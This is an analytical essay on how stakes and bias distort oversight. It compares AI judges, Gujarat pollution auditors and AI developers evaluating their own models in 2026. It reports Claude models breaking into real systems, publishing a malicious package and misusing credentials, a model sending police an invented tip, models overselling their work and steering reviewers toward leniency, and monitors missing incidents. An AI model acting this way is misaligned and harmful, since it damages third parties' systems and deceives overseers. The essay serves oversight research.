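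The remaining bias may also arise without the judge having a stake in the rating. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. If the hospital's AI and its AI judge have both learned the same wrong formula for children's doses, the judge will approve the faulty software even though it gains nothing by doing so. When a judge rates its own wrong answer, it shares the misconception behind it, whereas another model's wrong answer may contain a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues' correction could therefore leave some effect of shared errors in the result. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing other models' answers that contain the same mistake.

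### Changing what the verdict leads to

The earlier test for human overseers, which changes only the incentive, can also show whether an AI judge approves poor work because it has a stake in the verdict or because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Researchers give the judge the same work each time and change only what they tell it about the consequences of its verdict. Suppose a judge approves a model's poor work after being told that rejection would lead to the model's shutdown. The table shows how often it should approve the same work under two other conditions.

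| Why the judge approves the poor work | If rejection has no consequence | If rejection benefits the model |
|---|---|---|
| It can't see the fault, or makes the same mistake itself | As often | As often |
| Any mention of consequences makes it lenient | Less often | As often |
| It favours whichever verdict is better for the model | Less often | Less often still |

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this test in *Context Over Content*. Three AI judges classified 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. The answers ranged from harmless to borderline to openly dangerous. The judges worked under four conditions. In one, they were told nothing about consequences. In the others, they were told that low scores would get the model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently withdrawn, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users.

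On the two sets of safety questions, the judges called answers unsafe about 3 percentage points less often on average when they knew of a consequence. The largest drop was on borderline answers, which a DeepSeek-R1 model called unsafe 23.3% of the time instead of 33.1%. If a strategic AI faced that judge in the earlier testing game and couldn't recognise tests, it could misbehave about 1.4 times as often at the same risk of detection.

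Since the work never changed, shared mistakes can't explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but ten of those showed no change. About three quarters of the other 62 moved towards leniency. On a third set of questions, about general quality, all three judges instead became stricter towards answers that refused to help.

Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make the judges stricter, and they call the leniency they found a paradox. It would be paradoxical in a judge concerned about the public, but a judge that favoured the model would be lenient in all three conditions, because a high score always left the model better off. The results also fit their own suggestion that any talk of high stakes makes these judges avoid conflict. The experiment is missing the condition in the last column of the table, where rejection benefits the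 model. Permanent withdrawal is worse for the model than retraining but had slightly less effect on the judges, which counts against their having a strong stake in the model's fate.

The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. However, their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in discussions of dangerous answers, so the search itself may have failed. In the peer-preservation replication, by contrast, Kimi K2.5 recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified its actions in 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved.

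Gupta and colleagues suggest blind evaluation, in which the judge isn't told the consequences of its verdict. This should work if the judge can't infer them from the material it sees. Blinding wouldn't help with mistakes that the judge shares with the AI it checks. To catch those, the hospital would need a judge that makes different mistakes.

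## Experiments with human auditors paid by the firms they audit

Outside AI, auditors with a stake in their verdicts are common. Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who certify their accounts, and many food producers and factories do the same with their inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of removing that stake in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

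### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid a certified audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

The regulator thought the audit reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality, although its rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed a firm that filed false reports to lose its certificate. Auditors probably skipped many measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. If the plant and the auditor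 had already agreed on what to report, neither had any reason to pay for laboratory tests.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a random half of them to a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
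3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants that had stayed in the ordinary system. Their auditors didn't know this might happen, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported under each system with what an independent team found.

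### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% as above it. In the backchecks, 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were above the limit. If the cluster in the auditors' reports had come from plants doing just enough to comply, it would have appeared in the backchecks too.

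The table covers all the pollutants and is worked out from the paper's estimates.

| System | Who took the reading | Readings within the limit | Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Auditor | 85% | 37% |
| Ordinary | Backcheck | 56% | 10% |
| Reformed | Auditor | 67% | 18% |
| Reformed | Backcheck | 62% | 9% |

If the difference between the first two rows measures what the auditors hid, they hid about 65% of the violations in the ordinary system and about 14% in the reformed system.

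Part of the gap between auditors' reports and backchecks could reflect the plants' behaviour rather than false reporting, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and some may have run their filters harder on those days. But plants in the reformed system had at least as much reason to do this, since their auditors were more likely to report what they measured, and their gap was only about 5 percentage points.

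The improvement appeared within the same audit firms, so better auditors don't explain it either. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed system. This comes close to the test for a stake described at the start, in which the overseer's skill stays the same and only the incentive changes, but the reform also gave the firms enough money to do the measuring.

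The plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the ordinary one, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of this difference, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

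Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. This suggests that an honest report changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on it. Similarly, if a hospital installs software with minor faults whatever its overseer reports, paying for a more honest overseer won't give the AI a reason to fix those faults.

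### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment, central payment or backchecks would have worked alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone occasionally repeats the readings. If nobody repeats the readings, auditors can keep the higher fee and report whatever they like, or take a secret payment from the plant. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

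There is weaker evidence on two parts of the reform. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported under the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. The timing suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed that year. Audit firms that had recently been backchecked at a plant in the ordinary system also reported more accurately at other plants in that system, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

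Gujarat later changed its scheme in response to the findings, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt only some of the remedies. They assign auditors randomly, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports, and bar auditors with financial ties to the project. But Mongabay India notes that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later government guidelines. If the fees are too low to cover the measurements, the national system could repeat a fault of Gujarat's old scheme.

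The Gujarat auditors' financial stake seems to have mainly affected what they reported and how they looked for evidence. An auditor who never took a sample and wrote down a figure just under the limit can hardly have believed it was a real reading. But the researchers didn't ask the auditors what they believed, and most judgements about software leave more room for self-deception than a pollution reading does.

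### What auditors believe in private

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate what people report from what they believe. They began with 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, though nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. The half who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the half who imagined working for an outside investor.

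The difference is modest, but it appeared even though nobody's income depended on the answers and the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the title of the consent form they signed included "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, and each had an agent advising them. Everyone read the same information. The agents first gave their advice openly, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen.

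The private estimates were still biased. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' estimates.

The researchers also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat $9, others a payment that rose with their client's profit, and the rest a small fee plus any future business the client chose to give them. The payment scheme affected the public advice. Agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other groups, and most of the changes they suggested favoured the client even more. But the scheme had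 no significant effect on the private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from the client's success, were biased.

Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a client distorts private beliefs more than money does. Their evidence that answering to a client distorts beliefs is stronger than their evidence that money matters less. The experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, and the sums were small, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The agents had also advised their clients just before giving their private estimates, and may have persuaded themselves by doing so.

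In a third experiment, every agent earned a flat fee, but their private estimates were still biased, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers offered a bet on whether their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, 57% took it, though only 25% of all the estimates were that close.

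The flat-fee agents are the hardest case for someone modelling an overseer. Their verdict payoff *b* is zero, so they would count as disinterested in a model that represents the stake only as a payment. Augias and Barreto's model of wishful thinking could describe them only if the modeller included the client's gains among the things the agent hopes for. Similarly, a hospital's overseer might still favour a launch after the hospital abolished their launch bonus, because they still worked for the people who wanted it.

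Accuracy pay appears to have helped in Gujarat but left a large bias in the laboratory. One likely reason is that the Gujarat auditors could earn the extra money by measuring properly, while the laboratory agents had only a fixed packet of information and couldn't learn anything new about the company by trying harder to be fair. Engelmann and colleagues similarly found that bonuses reduced wishful thinking only among people who could look longer at the evidence and did so. The Gujarat reform also changed whom the auditors depended on, whereas the laboratory agents earned their accuracy bonus while still working for a client.

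### People who check an AI's answers without a stake

Overseers can make many errors even when they gain nothing from a favourable verdict. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge an AI's answers on subjects they knew little about: contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers. For each question, they first stated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, without help from any other AI, they gave their final probabilities. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

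GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done just as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answers were right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment.

Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. A Bayesian who knew how reliable the evidence was would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer after investigating it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question. Alternatively, there may have been misleading material online about the questions that fooled GPT-4, and participants may have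 taken it at face value.

The same thing happened among the 39 participants in the second wave of the experiment, who earned $15 for every correct answer. They had a reason to be accurate and the means to find better evidence, which seemed to be enough in Gujarat. But a pollution auditor reads a number from an instrument, while these participants had to decide which sources to look for and how to interpret them, after reading a persuasive answer.

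In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people each discussed four questions with an OpenAI chatbot. On average, the conversations multiplied the odds they gave to the chatbot's preferred answer by about 3.8. The factor was about 2.9 for those who first read arguments for both answers, compared with 5 for the rest. Those who read the arguments also did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, though not overall. Telling a random half of the participants about a £6 bonus for questioning the chatbot well made no significant difference.

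*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version of the paper published the following year, cautions that these results apply only to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about the prospects for overseeing AI in general. The results do show that a high rate of wrong approvals is not by itself evidence of a conflict of interest. They also point to a strategy that an AI could use against any overseer: getting the overseer to read its conclusion before looking at the evidence. Central payment and random assignment would not prevent this, but a hospital could have its overseer test the software before reading the AI's report.

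A stake in the outcome could make confirmation bias worse. Recchia and colleagues mention that people who evaluate an AI may expect it to be safe before they start, partly because their institution would benefit from a good result. Looking for evidence that confirms this expectation would then strengthen it.

None of these experiments pays a randomly chosen group for approving an AI's work. Researchers could add this to the 48-question design by paying a third of the participants for each AI answer they approve, another third for each one they reject, and the rest a flat fee. Everyone would also give a private estimate and earn money for its accuracy, as in Moore and colleagues' experiments. If payment for approval changed the verdicts but not the private estimates, it would be affecting what participants reported rather than what they believed. If the estimates changed too, that would suggest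 the payment affected belief. But if participants had also spent less time on research, the payment might have changed their estimates by reducing their search for evidence.

### From factories to AI systems

The Gujarat remedies rely on someone being able to repeat the auditor's measurement. This is easier for some verdicts on AI than it was for pollution, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can save an AI and let a second team run exactly the same tests on it. The hospital can also recalculate a sample of doses. But there is no measurement to repeat for a verdict that an AI has no intention of deceiving anyone. A backcheck would only produce a second person's opinion, and that person might want the same result or have read the same persuasive explanation.

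Even where a backcheck is possible, an AI could adapt to it much faster than a plant could. Each plant had three audits a year and its managers had to work out how to respond, whereas an AI may receive thousands of verdicts during training, which adjusts it towards whatever wins approval. The auditors' accuracy pay depended on nine measures of pollution. A plant manager would have had to think of a way to release waste that none of them captured, but an AI could come to exploit such a gap through training without anyone looking for it. The improvement that Duflo and colleagues measured over two years might therefore fade sooner with an AI, unless the people doing the backchecks kept changing what they measured.

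They warn that even in Gujarat the results might weaken over time, for instance if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. The colleges were a good choice because the rules barred them from auditing these plants, so they had no clients among the plants to protect. An organisation that repeats another's AI evaluations would need similar independence from the developers.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so no single plant mattered much to most of them. If only five organisations could evaluate the most advanced AI systems and only a few developers built them, each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again and might hope for other work from it in the meantime. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn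 how a client works. The same would probably apply to complicated AI systems, but long assignments also give the auditor time to adopt the client's point of view.

Random assignment and central payment require someone outside the developer to choose and pay the auditor. A developer that judges its own model can have others repeat its measurements, but its staff still work for the company that wants to release the model.

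## How AI developers judged their own models in 2026

In 2026, the leading AI developers still decided for themselves whether their models were safe enough to release. President Trump's administration encouraged them to police themselves, and most of what the public knew about the risks came from the companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic published several assessments of its Claude models that year and let outsiders review some of them.

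### Who gains from a favourable verdict

A developer that approves its own model can start selling it. Anthropic had a further reason to want good results, because it was planning a public share offering for November that NDTV says could be the largest ever. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules on which dangers require which precautions), is also a co-founder. If he owns shares, as founders usually do, he gains when a launch goes ahead and investors like it.

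METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, is the outside reviewer that appears most often. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also needs developers to grant it access again for future reviews. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that this need affected both the design of the review and smaller decisions along the way. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. METR therefore has a stake of its own, though a much smaller one than the developer's.

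Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment on a series of claims graded in words. According to the report, models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is "very unlikely". The evidence includes experience with earlier models, alignment tests and monitoring of AI use inside the company. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, though an AI judge may share the mistakes of the models it reviews.

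### Two readings of the same break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

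Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew this interpretation six weeks later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. The company adds that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

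The new interpretation is based partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the incident, one at a time, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When questioned, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

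The comparison with fresh copies comes close to the test for a stake, because the copies had the same abilities and saw the same outputs but had no half-finished task to justify. However, the original had also read instructions that gave it a reason to expect a simulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stake.

Anthropic's own mistake in July is harder to classify. The milder reading, that a test had been badly configured, suited the company because it was less alarming to customers than a model that attacks strangers' computers. But it was also the obvious reading for anyone who had mainly read the model's reasoning and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is how Anthropic explains the mistake. Anthropic later tested new AI monitors, which had no financial interest in the answer and read a model's reasoning to detect sabotage and recklessness. They also missed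 the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at risk.

### What the tests could not detect

Anthropic's checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In one it has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

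Even the 30% is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. It also searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no single cause.

Redwood Research makes a broader complaint about Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safety at release. The author of the Redwood post writes that the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models, but that in practice the models often oversold their work and played down problems. The author attributes part of this gap to using the models in an unusual way, on long and difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and suggests that another part comes from Anthropic tailoring its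 models too closely to its own measurements and its staff's experience. The rest might come from commercial incentives to understate problems, or from other biases.

Only this last part concerns a stake, and the post doesn't try to measure it. The post mostly argues that the tests are weak, which would be a problem for an honest reader too. Its evidence is also limited, coming mostly from one person's experience with two models. The author gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would become much rarer within a year.

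Using a second AI as a reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. In the author's experience, AIs that call in reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to gentler reviews. Reviewers also miss cheating more often when they aren't told what kind to look for. An independent reviewer would therefore still need to receive both the work and the instructions from someone other than the AI under review.

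Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that developers' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made models better aligned or only better at alignment tests. Anthropic takes a similar view of safety tests in general, saying that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

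In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR's agreement depended on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In March, METR had been more favourable in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finding that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

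METR concluded from the pilot that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents didn't have the means to make one hard to shut down.

### Disagreements that favour the developer

If a developer's errors come only from weak evidence, some should overstate the risk and others understate it. In three cases where Anthropic's view changed or outsiders disagreed with it, its view was the milder one. It interpreted the break-ins as operational failures, it described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more favourably than Redwood's author would have, and it may have been too lenient in judging how much AI had sped up its own research.

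The third case concerns a threshold in Anthropic's policy that is meant to give early warning of risks from automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, Cotra took these findings to mean that Anthropic had already reached what its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

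Three mild judgements are weak evidence of bias. If an unbiased judge's errors were equally likely to go either way, all three would be on the mild side one time in eight. The cases also aren't a random sample, because critics look for understated risks, and a company that overstated one would probably attract less attention.

A clearer example is Anthropic's letter to Congress, which said the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the letter in a list of complaints, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled it better. The letter gave the people who might regulate Anthropic the most convenient reading for the company, but it doesn't show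 whether anyone there knew better when writing it.

Anthropic also changed its rules. Its August risk report includes revised thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These changes alone are weak evidence of motive, because a revision can correct a badly drafted rule. Competitive pressure is more visible in the version of the policy that took effect in February, which dropped a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

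A rule that stops applying when competitors are close can't restrain a company that usually has close competitors. The developer's interests can shape the rule before any test results exist, so they can have an effect even if nobody misreads a result.

### Verdicts that cost the developer something

Some decisions in 2026 went against the developer's interest in launching a model. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters (2026) reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. An overseer whose interest in launching outweighed everything else would have released the model or found a reason to excuse the results.

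Anthropic replaced its mild account of the break-ins with a harsher one after a much wider search. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This scan found all four known incidents again but no others as serious. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

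METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. This investigation is separate from METR's November report on the speed of research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

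In October, Anthropic disclosed more unauthorised actions on real websites. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to create and carry out examples of using web pages. It filled in a form about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which ended up as spam. Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

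In the August report, the company had also raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. Amodei adds that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He estimates that the company probably gave up much of a lead of several months by waiting. Anthropic benefits if people believe this estimate.

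None of this shows how OpenAI or Anthropic usually decides, because a company can reject one model for good reasons and still be too lenient with others. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that the companies building AI aren't nearly careful enough.

### When approving a faulty model is expensive

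These decisions may also have served the companies' interests. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another incident soon afterwards could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws.

Suppose, for illustration, that a launch is worth 100 to a company and that a scandal over a fault would cost it 500. A company that knows about the fault and cares only about money will hold the model back if the fault has more than a 20% chance of coming to light. The threat of a scandal can therefore outweigh the company's stake in the verdict, though it isn't strictly part of that stake, because the company pays only if the model really is faulty.

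The threat of liability works best for faults that outsiders notice. A company may discover that an AI has broken into its systems and demand an explanation. When an AI oversells its research or skips the difficult parts, there is no such victim, and nobody may ever trace the damage back to the AI. Fear of liability could therefore make a developer strict about break-ins but lenient about overselling. The threat is also weaker against an overseer who sincerely believes there is no fault, since the penalty in the model of wishful thinking barely affected that overseer's decisions.

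A bonus for each fault found gives testers a reason to overstate faults rather than hide them. A tester could exaggerate how biased a model's reasoning is, because that is harder for others to confirm than whether a program breaks into a server.

Reputation can have the same effect as a bonus. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who has studied such biases, suggests that people who work on AI risk may be attached to seeing themselves as far-sighted or as willing to face the possibility of doom. A developer can also have mixed interests. Anthropic cites the difficulty of testing as one reason to slow AI development across the industry, so an alarming finding about its own model also supports a policy it favours.

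### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to METR's.

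The table compares these tiers with METR's earlier work. It includes the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the report Anthropic published in August.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and other non-public information | METR, but companies could redact non-public information or leave silently |
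| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic, which could veto or redact the review |
| METR's November report on research speed | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | METR, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| First tier, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
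| Second tier | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly |
| Third tier, so far only METR | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk teams see | The evaluator, on similar terms to the second tier |

In every row, the developer either chooses the evaluator or decides whether to take part. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. This removes the most direct payment for a favourable verdict, but an evaluator still has an interest in keeping its access.

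The third tier does the most to stop an overseer from hiding a fault it has found. METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, and can object publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they made minor changes after its comments but did not change any of their conclusions.

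Redactions mattered much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to speed up their own research, which would increase the risk.

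The commercial and safety reasons favour the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which was decisive. That work also began before the embedded arrangement and separately from it, so it is a poor guide to how strictly Anthropic will apply the narrower categories agreed in October. These include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

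Embedding evaluators in a company does less to prevent wishful thinking, because after months in its office they may start to see things as its staff do. METR was already close to the industry. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest, but readers can't correct for the resulting bias without knowing how large it is.

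Cotra proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own view and notice if an evaluator is too friendly. This would also expose evaluators who are too alarmed. The proposal depends on the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

Embedding may help most with the search for evidence. The essay on motivated reasoning cites a meta-analysis in which people's odds of choosing evidence that agreed with them were nearly twice those of choosing evidence that didn't. When people judged the quality of evidence given to them, their ratings typically shifted by only 8% to 16%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a reviewer who reads only what the developer has selected could miss much of the bias. The October reviewers were in that position, while the embedded team can look for evidence itself. Even the prospect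 of outside review can help, since Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. If the researchers chose part of the material at random, that would at least keep the developer from predicting what they will skip.

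### Audit laws and the White House accord

METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and Gyges points out that the company can withdraw that consent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluators in general. It describes audit requirements as still taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress.

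An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 can make audits compulsory, which would prevent the silent exit that METR had to offer developers in its pilot. A register of auditors, the subject of California's AB 1405, could give auditors something to lose if those who file false reports can be struck off. But in Gujarat, audits were compulsory and auditors could lose their certificates, and neither rule kept auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them.

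The effect of these measures therefore depends on how auditors are appointed and paid, and on what access they have. An auditor whom the state appoints and pays might still see only what the developer selects. If the auditor may report only to the developer, a finding might never reach anyone who would act on it. Auditors would need a right to see the raw transcripts and test results, and a right to publish, which the developer couldn't withdraw.

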